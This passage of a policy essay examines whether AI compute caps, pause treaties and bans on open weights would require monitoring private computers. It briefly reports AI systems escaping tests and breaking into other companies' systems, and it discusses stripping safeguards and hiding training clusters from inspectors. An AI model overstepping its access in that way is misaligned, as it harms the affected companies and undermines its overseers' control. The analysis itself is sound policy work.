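These cases show that officials stretch vague powers, but they are weaker evidence that officials would go on to inspect private computers. The phone records came from telephone companies, which had already collected them, and Congress ended the bulk programme in 2015. By analogy, the records most at risk would be chip registers, cloud companies' customer files and download logs. Searching individual machines would require new equipment or software, and owners would be more likely to notice.

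Chau expects expansion for a different reason. He thinks a neutral cap on computing power would be a reasonable compromise in theory, but that interest groups would turn it into something else. He argues that a state that demands to know everything about an activity will eventually demand to control it. Howard (2023) predicts in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power without making people safer. Policy analyst Adam Thierer complains that regulators are accepting the real danger of authoritarian control of computation to avoid a hypothetical one.

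Mowshowitz replied that this kind of argument would count against almost any law, since almost every law bans something and gives officials some power to look for it. Critics would therefore have to explain why AI chips are different from medicines or illegal images. 1a3orn's explanation was that if AI systems come to do most of the thinking that matters, a government that decides which systems may exist controls something far more important than medicines. This is a serious reason to keep such laws narrow, but it concerns the power to forbid models, which a government could abuse without looking inside a private computer.

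Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, warns in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026) that a dissident who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude leaves her questions with a company that may have to hand them to the authorities. A local model avoids this, although Gladstein says that models small enough for a phone are still too weak for the AI assistants that activists need. His concern applies to any limit that takes local models away, so a ban on publishing new weights would hurt the dissident even if nobody looked at her laptop.

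### How many copies are too many?

The logical argument depends mostly on the premise that even a few remaining copies of a forbidden model are too many. Without that premise, an enforcer can accept that some people will keep copies and rely on rules for chip makers, developers and websites. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects the premise most directly, arguing that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies. Mowshowitz accepts that some models could be too dangerous to release, but he would restrict them at publication. In *AI #179 Part 2*, he writes that no bill can deal with catastrophic risks if it also lets anyone publish any open model regardless of what the government decides.

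A made-up example shows how much the risk depends on who ends up with copies. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder regardless of punishment. Suppose three million people were going to download a model that made this easy, and one person in a million would use it that way. On average, three of the downloaders would be attackers, and the chance of at least one would be about 95%. If a rule for websites stopped 99% of the downloads at random, without anyone searching a computer, 30,000 people would still get the model, but the chance of an attack would fall to about 3%.

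The rule would mostly stop people who were merely curious, while someone planning an attack would look harder for a copy. If all three attackers found one, the rule would have reduced downloads by 99% but prevented no attacks. This is the best case for the critics' argument, and it requires a model that lets one person do enormous harm and attackers who are good at finding files but cannot do the same damage without the model.

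Even then, software that searched private computers might not be enough, because an attacker could keep the weights on a memory stick and run them on an old PC without the software. Bostrom's panopticon avoids this problem by watching people wherever they are, which is far more than most critics mean by monitoring computers. Inspecting devices makes the most sense when rules for websites leave too many copies in circulation but society can tolerate the few that a search would miss.

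How long the danger lasts also matters. In Bostrom's account, a period of vulnerability can end when protection becomes good and cheap enough. A model that finds flaws in today's software becomes much less useful to attackers once everyone has repaired them, so delaying its release by a year could prevent most of the harm even if copies leaked later. A recipe for a disease with no vaccine could stay dangerous for decades. For a model that could provide such a recipe, the argument for inspecting devices would be strongest if the weights were already public. If they were not, a government could still try to prevent their release or stop anyone from training the model.

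## Can a pause be enforced by watching only chips and large clusters?

A government that wants to stop dangerous models before they exist has to control training. Several groups have proposed ways to do this through chip factories and data centres. Their plans exclude home computers because these are too weak to train a large model. But training gets cheaper every year, and some supporters of a pause admit that limits on data centres will not work forever.

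### Whose computers the plans would cover

The strictest plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how many calculations anyone may use to train a model. Training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a fifth of what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b, would be forbidden. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission.

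The coalition would enforce these limits by monitoring hardware. Within 120 days, member states would have to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Chips in large data centres could stay where they were, but the owner of a smaller group might have to move it into a data centre and use it remotely.

Anyone could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without registering them, as long as they did not link them to other chips to get around the limit. A gaming PC has far less computing power than that. But governments would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so a hobbyist who bought a few data-centre chips might appear in sales records.

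*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests that people be allowed to own up to eight of the most advanced 2024 chips without monitoring. On the book's website, in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they admit that something would be lost under this limit. But nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so the limit would restrict few people, and they believe that a limit set too high could kill everyone. The website's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets the limit at 16 and notes that this is twice what the book called clearly safe. Both numbers are guesses, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need.

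The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a scenario called Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments slow AI progress instead of stopping it, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The writer Scott Alexander lists the plan's chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Companies that make AI chips, buy them or house them in data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts, such as the size of each run, and would have to be able to prove what code they were running. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely. Owners of phones and laptops would not need a licence.

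### The comparison with prescription drugs

Critics called Plan A a "global panopticon". Alexander replies that its rules resemble those for controlled substances such as Xanax and Adderall in the United States. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government and submit to inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. The system annoys doctors and patients and sometimes causes shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most other people never notice the rules. He argues that chips should be easier to regulate than drugs because fewer, larger companies make them.

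He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about average regulation into the most strictly regulated 5% of American industries. He also points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration ordered makers of certain AI chips to check the identity of their customers and their customers' customers. As far as he knows, none of the people who attacked Plan A commented on that order.

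The comparison with Xanax is good evidence that a state can inspect factories and dealers without searching everyone's home. It is less reassuring about records, since the pharmacy database covers individual patients. Alexander also acknowledges that the ban on cocaine led to unannounced police raids and street searches. Chip rules would be more likely to stay like the rules for Xanax if most people could still legally get the computing power they wanted. The comparison also leaves out that the computing power needed to train a given AI model shrinks each year, unlike the amount of Xanax needed to harm someone.

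Alexander considers whether someone could train a model on ordinary devices instead. He cites Plan A's estimate that one frontier training run would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. He says the Chinese government might just manage to enlist that many, but could not do so secretly.

The danger would increase if the world made many more devices. Plan A proposes acting if production of consumer hardware is on course to reach about twice its current level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. Governments could then cap production with tradable permits, which would work like a tax on new devices. Alternatively, manufacturers could redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, which would be an endpoint restriction rather than a form of monitoring. Phones and laptops that people already owned would keep their old chips.

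The estimate of 5 to 10% also depends on current training methods. If the computation needed to train the same model fell by two-thirds each year, 0.2 to 0.4% of today's devices would be enough after three years. An organiser would still have to coordinate millions of people's devices over slow connections, so someone with money could evade a pause more easily by hiding a cluster of AI chips.

### How small a cluster can an enforcer find?

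*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what enforcement would require as the forbidden training runs got smaller. Inspectors would have to stop registered data centres from breaking the rules, keep new chips out of unregistered ones, and find undeclared clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two tasks would remain manageable. Inspectors would know where the registered chips were and could cut off their power if all else failed. Only a few companies make the essential parts of new chips, so governments could track production or, as a last resort, halt it.

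Undeclared clusters are harder, because the signs that give them away fade with size:

- A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that normally stands beside much larger ones, so it looks odd from a satellite.
- A cluster of 1,000 can use the kind of cooling units found on hospitals and supermarkets.
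- A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary commercial air conditioning.

In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. A load of 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 H100s, would also be hard to pick out in electricity records among millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

In *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a pause seems enforceable if a forbidden run needs more than roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents and the owner makes no effort to hide them. If the owner does try to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The paper does not cover gaming cards or ordinary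 processors.

Sales records help, but they have gaps too. Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. If there were 20.2 million, the other 1.5% would be about 300,000. That is more than the roughly 100,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares associate with a leading training run in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, although the missing chips would probably have more than one owner.

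MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is more than 600 times smaller than the cluster that satellites can reliably find. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI admits that clusters that small probably cannot be monitored reliably. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at half its top speed could exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ calculations in a little over three weeks. To catch it, governments would need sales records, compulsory declarations, informants and inspections of suspicious buildings. This extensive investigation would target people who have bought hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of equipment.

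Someone might also spread a training run over many small sites, each below the limit. The treaty always prohibited this, but inspectors who found one site could not easily have shown that it belonged to a larger network. MIRI simulated such schemes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) and changed the treaty as a result. Owners must now also register any group of chips with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier run and requires five times as many sites, bringing the total to tens of thousands. Technicians would have to visit each one without anybody revealing the operation.

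The new rule would cover some recent projects. Covenant-72B's organisers expected each participant to have a server with eight B200 chips, which holds about 1,440 GB of memory and would have to be registered. The rule is much less likely to affect gamers. MIRI's explanation mentions high-bandwidth memory, the type in data-centre chips, but the new definition covers "accelerator memory", which might include the memory on gaming cards. Even if it does, exceeding the limit would take more than 40 RTX 5090 cards.

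### What happens as training gets cheaper

A limit of 16 H100s looks very safe today. At 16-bit precision, one H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If 16 H100s ran at half their top speed, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, the estimate for Grok 4, would take:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 1,980 years

If the computation needed to reach the same level of ability fell to a third each year, it would be about 59,000 times smaller after ten years (3¹⁰ = 59,049). The 16 H100s could then train an equally capable model in about 12 days.

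The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which MIRI's treaty relies on. MIRI adds that the trend in more recent data appears to be "much faster". Epoch AI estimates about sixfold a year. The table shows how long training a model as capable as Grok 4 would take at each rate, both on 16 H100s and on a cluster of 10,000, which an enforcer could probably find.

| Years of progress | 16 H100s, threefold a year | 16 H100s, sixfold a year | 10,000 H100s, threefold a year |
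|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,980 years | 1,980 years | 3.2 years |
| 2 | 220 years | 55 years | 4 months |
| 5 | 8 years | 3 months | 5 days |
| 10 | 12 days | 17 minutes | 28 minutes |

These figures are rough, and nobody knows whether progress can continue at such rates for ten years. Memory is also a constraint. At 16 bytes per parameter, 16 H100s can hold only about 80 billion parameters during training, so a model trained with less computation would also have to be smaller. MIRI's greatest fear is superintelligence, which might need far more computation than a model as capable as Grok 4. In that case, the limits would last longer.

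Still, the table shows a problem for a long pause. At the threefold rate, a run that would take 1,980 years today would take less than one year after seven years of progress. At the sixfold rate, this would happen within five years. MIRI thinks the halt may have to last for decades. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A's pause could also continue indefinitely if nobody had found out how to make more powerful systems safe.

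To keep covering the same level of AI ability, governments would have to lower the registration limit as quickly as the computing power needed for training fell. At the threefold rate, the limit would drop from 16 H100s to about half of one after three years and a fifteenth of one after five. A good gaming card is more powerful than a fifteenth of an H100, so the rule would by then cover ordinary people's computers.

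MIRI accepts this conclusion. Scher and colleagues write that if the trend continued, common consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would be morally undesirable.

In an earlier MIRI paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list the measures that a halt might need. One is to limit sales of personal computers and gaming cards and perhaps require monitoring of some of them. They rate the technology for this as undeveloped. They hope to exempt consumer computers, but say this may not be possible if sufficiently advanced models have already spread or if dangerous training takes very little computing power. Critics who expect a pause to lead to monitoring of PCs can therefore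 quote its supporters, although the supporters describe such monitoring as what might happen if their plan came too late or failed.

### Slowing down research and chips

MIRI proposes to stop training from getting cheaper. Its treaty would ban or closely supervise research that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much less expensive to train. It would also restrict research into better AI chips, better ways to make them, and methods for training outside monitored facilities. These restrictions could later extend to research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Scientists could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as diagnosing diseases.

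Scher and colleagues call such a ban controversial and "normally a bad idea", but see no alternative. They believe it would be practical because few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and say people in the field commonly put the number critical to frontier models in the hundreds. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers.

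One precedent for secret science is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private person had discovered it. American courts have never settled whether this is compatible with free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped a case that might have decided it.

Other figures in the same treaty make the ban look harder to enforce. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics of the technology. Scher and colleagues admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. In its discussion of thresholds, MIRI warns that research bans would be harder to verify if AI systems that can do AI research became widespread. An enforcer could then no longer count capable people to estimate how much research was possible.

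The ban would also bring back some of the surveillance that the limits on chips are meant to avoid. Barnett and colleagues list monitoring AI researchers' computers among the measures that might be necessary. This would affect far fewer people than monitoring every gaming PC, but it would be closer to what critics fear than inspecting data centres would be, because it would cover what people write and which ideas they test.

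The AI Futures Project would also slow research, but its Plan A would require companies to publish the research behind their models, according to Alexander. This is meant to let any company with enough computing power build something comparable, so that no single government can control the technology. Publication reduces the risk of a monopoly, but it also lets anyone with a hidden cluster learn the most efficient methods.

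A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement similarly objected that if researchers can share everything, someone will probably publish a method efficient enough to produce a dangerous model on modest hardware. A defender of the plan replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant thought that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. If that is right, limits on big clusters will also slow research, and the times in the table will shrink more slowly. If most progress instead comes from ideas that people can test on a few chips, the limits will fail sooner unless governments also restrict research.

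Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that these measures would work forever. They write that people could study existing models during a pause and use what they learn to invent more efficient methods. They also say that plans that don't stop AI development soon would restrict personal freedom more and be more likely to fail.

### Models that people already have

None of these plans would take away a model that somebody has already downloaded. MIRI's treaty lets people keep using models that existed before it took effect, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Scher and colleagues explain that preventing this isn't feasible because developers have published the weights of many such models. Someone with gpt-oss-120b on a server could keep running it, although no company could train a new model on the same scale.

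People could also continue to modify published models at home, including in ways that make them more dangerous. The treaty would forbid further training that uses more than 10²³ calculations and require approval for anything above 10²². Turning Covenant-72B into a chat assistant took about 6 × 10²¹ calculations, so it would not have needed approval, and fine-tuning that only removes a model's safeguards can take much less.

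Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander considers this a real loss of freedom but says it involves no surveillance, since nobody would check private computers for older models. In July 2026, he expected open-weight models to match Claude Fable and Mythos, which the US government had restricted in June, within 6 to 12 months if current trends continued. If he is right, people will have had several years to download such models before Plan A's ban begins.

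This is why MIRI wants governments to act before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues write that if merely running a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. Their treaty contains no such measures for people who run old models on a few chips of their own.

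## Can dangerous weights be stopped at release and on the platforms that distribute them?

Limits on chips don't remove existing models, but a government can still try to keep the next dangerous one from spreading. It can act before a developer publishes the weights, or afterwards through the websites, cloud companies and businesses that handle them. None of these controls requires anyone to inspect a private computer. They are strongest while the developer holds the only copy and weaken quickly after that. In July 2026, American officials considered several of them at once because a Chinese company was about to publish one of the best models in the world.

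### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July and promised to publish the weights on the 27th. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that Kimi K3 placed first, second and third in three independent rankings, although Moonshot said it still trailed the most powerful closed models.

The Trump administration then revived the idea of keeping Chinese models out of American companies. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, warned that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes softer options, including limits on government purchases, security warnings and the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence.

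Much of the case against Moonshot concerned how it made the model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of distilling American models on a large scale. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official also accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Even if both accusations are true, they don't show that the finished model is dangerous.

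More than 200 companies and organisations responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. They conceded that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they opposed a ban, arguing that attackers use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. The signatories included Hugging Face, GitHub, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are among the companies that would have had to carry out a ban on distribution.

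Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, denied that his company had ever asked for a ban. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for conquest or repression, which it could do without publishing any weights. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks that open weights may make such attacks more likely but that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry them out, so a ban on business use would miss the attackers. He proposed chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

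Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* points out that companies that sell closed models stand to gain from stricter scrutiny of open ones. That is a reason to carefully examine Amodei's case for testing, but not to discount his opposition to the ban, since the ban would have protected his company from competition.

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The ban that officials reportedly considered in July would have applied to American companies, but not to websites or hobbyists who already had the weights.

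Moonshot published the weights, and by the start of December the US government had not imposed a general ban. It had mostly restricted what it uses itself. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found in mid-October that the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Four days later, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Congress was considering wider limits on government use. It was also considering a bill, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

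### Testing models and withholding those that fail

Testing before release requires the developer to give a government or an independent laboratory access to the model. The testers can test it on the developer's servers or their own, so they don't need to inspect anyone else's computers.

The United States has a system for reviewing models before release, but it leaves out American open-weight models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that President Trump signed an order in June letting the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. Under the details the White House showed companies on 4 August, developers would voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Open American models would be exempt unless, perhaps, they later made a leap in capability. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded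 from US frontier model review*, adds that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls this exemption a mistake. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt the new model from the tests the old one needed.

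Users can strip out the safeguards that made an open model pass such tests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of doing so at a few thousand dollars in computing for Zhipu's latest model. A common objection is that this makes the tests pointless for open models. As MacCarthy replies, people can get around the safeguards of closed models too. However, a closed developer can still watch for abuse and shut off access. Testing an open model with its safeguards removed answers the objection better, because attackers will be able to use it in that form. If the stripped model cannot help with a serious attack, it can be published safely.

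A test limits distribution only if the developer must withhold the weights of a model that fails. Barring publication is the most effective control on distribution because, if the developer obeys and nobody steals the weights, websites have no file to remove and users can't have a copy at home.

Weights have to be stopped before users download them, however. In April 2024, a Microsoft team published a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later because the team had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Some users had already downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again.

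The main source of leakage is foreign developers. One country's law doesn't bind them, and the best open models have been only months behind the best closed ones. Amodei therefore says that testing would have to be global and include China. MacCarthy suggests making safety tests a condition of selling or offering any model in the American market. This would give foreign developers who want American customers a reason to cooperate, but the US would have very little influence over a developer willing to release its weights for free.

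### Export controls on weights

Export controls normally restrict what people may send abroad. They fit open weights badly because posting a file on a public website immediately makes it available worldwide.

In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule made a broad exception for weights that developers release publicly. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

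Removing the exception would effectively bar open publication because, as Just Security explains, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights. Removing it would also do little about misuse within the exporting country, since an American with a licensed copy could use it to commit a crime in America without exporting anything.

Hosted models are easier to control. The June 2026 order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the government lifted it nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards, according to Foreign Policy In Focus's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). The Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 the day after the order. Z.ai advertised it as a model that any company could download and run on its own hardware, regardless of borders, according to an article in Lawfare.

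Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoint for an American model is the moment before publication. If the model is Chinese, American law can restrict only what the developer needs from abroad, mainly chips, rented computing power and access to American models for distillation.

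Recent measures have moved in that direction. Since 19 November 2026, data centres that use controlled chips have needed a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Zhou reports that Anthropic has made distillation harder by limiting access to its models' reasoning and banning tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic says this cut by 90 to 99% the reasoning that others could extract. These measures may delay or weaken the next Chinese model, but they do not affect one that is already finished.

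Being on the Entity List has not stopped Zhipu from publishing leading models or Americans from using them, although *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* says that a listing would effectively block Americans from using a company's technology without a licence. A listing mainly restricts what Americans supply to the company, whereas the weights go from the company to Americans and are free. Sanctions on payments would also miss much of this use. Airbnb and DoorDash both use Chinese models, but neither had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

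### Can websites and cloud companies contain a published model?

If a publicly released model had failed a safety test, MacCarthy would ban it from the places where people normally find it. He calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea. He argues that users need a platform like Hugging Face to download weights, or a cloud company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and that American law can reach all of these. Banning a model this way would push it underground rather than eliminate it, and ordinary companies and users would find it as unattractive as other goods on the dark web.

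Tony Peng objects that weights spread within minutes and that a ban would stop only the law-abiding. MacCarthy compares this objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Many countries have restricted guns anyway, and he thinks the public is much safer as a result. Files are easier to copy than guns, but he also cites bans on child abuse images and copyright infringement, which make illegal files harder to find without eliminating them.

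Who is right depends partly on the size of the model. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a 30-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits takes about 20 minutes to download. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 TB at 4 bits and would need 31 hours:

1.4 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10⁸ bits per second = 112,000 seconds

A data centre with a connection a hundred times faster could copy it in about 19 minutes, so Peng is right that well-equipped organisations would get it quickly. But most people wanting to use Kimi K3 would still depend on a cloud company. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. MacCarthy's argument is strong for models of that size but much weaker for those that fit on a gaming graphics card.

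A ban on a model would require different things of cloud companies depending on the service they sell. Some choose a set of models, run them and charge for each request. These companies would only have to stop offering the banned model. Others rent out machines and let the customer decide what to load. They would have to inspect the customer's files or activity to enforce a ban, or else rely on the customer's promise not to use the model. Because the cloud company owns the machine, inspecting it would not be a search of a private device, but it could still expose private data.

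Strict rules for clouds could also drive some users to buy their own hardware, where no provider can see what they do. A very large model would require an expensive server that might appear in sales records, but a small one may run on a gaming PC the user already owns. The rules could therefore reduce the number of users while making the remaining ones harder to find.

### What happens to weights after a takedown?

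The best-known case is Meta's first LLaMA model. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to a complete copy. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, including GitHub and Hugging Face, but people kept sharing the files through BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces from one another instead of from a central site. Within weeks, a programmer published software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. In July, Meta made the next generation, Llama 2, available for anyone to download.

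The LLaMA and WizardLM-2 cases show that copies survive removal when a developer changes its mind or loses control of the weights, but they are poor evidence of what a determined government could achieve. Meta had to rely on copyright, and Microsoft had published WizardLM-2 under a licence that allowed others to share it. Neither case involved criminal penalties for hosting the files. Neither produced a reliable count of users before and after the takedown, so it is unclear how much removal reduces use.

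Models derived from the original are even harder to remove. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A platform can recognise an exact copy by its file's digital fingerprint, but rounding the weights or fine-tuning the model changes that fingerprint. The platform would then have to compare the models' weights or behaviour, and a distilled model, which is trained to imitate the original's outputs, may share none of its weights.

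The committee contrasts this with Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. Officials could at least locate the equipment and take it away.

### Bans on business use

An enforcer could check compliance with a ban on business use by reviewing companies' contracts, questioning staff or requiring a list of the AI models in each product. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the House committees recommended such a list, called an AI bill of materials. The committees also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Auditors might examine a company's servers, but they would have no reason to examine a customer's or a hobbyist's computer.

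These rules could change a great deal of ordinary use. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American providers' servers. One Airbnb assistant handles about 80,000 conversations a day. Cursor, a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. A company with a public product and thousands of employees would find it hard to hide for long that it was breaking a ban.

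Congress is also trying to deal with renamed models. Zhou describes a provision in the Senate's defence bill that would stop the Department of Defense from buying or using models from ten Chinese companies. It would also cover any model whose weights or training outputs derive substantially from theirs, whether through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. The provision was not yet law in October. Enforcing it would depend on developers keeping honest records, since it may be hard to tell from a product which model its makers started from.

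Such rules can reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, but they do little to stop attacks, as Amodei says. The House committee gives an example, though it doesn't draw this conclusion. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American ban on business use would not have applied to the attacker.

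A broad ban might even have hurt defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. Uren explains that their safeguards got in the way because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. GLM-5.2 came from a Chinese company on the Entity List, so a broad ban would have kept Hugging Face from using it.

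Opponents sometimes describe these restrictions as a threat to private computing. In Reason's *China Has Become an Excuse To Crack Down on AI Freedom* (2026), Matthew Petti accuses a coalition of foreign-policy hawks and safety activists of wanting to stop companies from running open-weight models on their own computers. That fairly describes a ban on business use, which would take real freedom from those companies but fall well short of monitoring what individuals run at home.

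Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favors replacing export controls that fail with action by the companies that provide access to models. A provider can respond to a particular abuse without taking the model away from everyone, but this approach depends on there being a provider, and someone running a small model at home doesn't need one.

### Why so much depends on China

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. A US congressional advisory body found that models from Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and other Chinese companies dominate the usage rankings on Hugging Face and on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. The Chinese government, but not the American one, can therefore stop many releases at the stage where a ban is most effective.

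Webster is certain that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Since Beijing allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, he infers that officials did not consider their risks unacceptable. Open releases also win China goodwill and customers abroad, help its start-ups attract money and staff, and let others supply the computing power that Chinese companies lack because of American chip controls.

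Webster thinks the Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to end open releases for fear that dissidents might use the models. Some observers expect it to, but he points out that the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach other people. He finds it more plausible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change the government's mind.

That possibility has become more serious since he wrote in August. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks without help, about as well as Mythos Preview, which five months earlier had been considered too dangerous for general release. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, American users would lose access to future versions but keep the ones they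 already had.

A Chinese halt would not end all open releases. American companies also publish weights, including Meta and Reflection AI, whose first model came out in October. But a halt would leave most of the strongest developers under the control of two governments, which could then test models and withhold the dangerous ones without tracking down copies around the world.

### Unreleased models and copied ones

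The table compares the controls before and after a model has spread. None of them involves inspecting a private device.

| Control | Who must obey | Effect if the weights are unreleased | Effect once people have copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers | Can identify a dangerous model in time | Can only warn people |
| Bar on publishing | Developers | Prevents local use unless weights leak | None on existing copies |
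| Export control on weights | Developers and exporters | Works like a bar on open publishing | Very little |
| Removal from websites | Hosting platforms | Nothing to remove | Deters casual users |
| Duties on clouds | Companies that run models or rent out servers | Nothing to block | Strong for huge models, weak for small ones |
| Ban on business use | Companies | Reduces the market for a future release | Stops open use by law-abiding firms |

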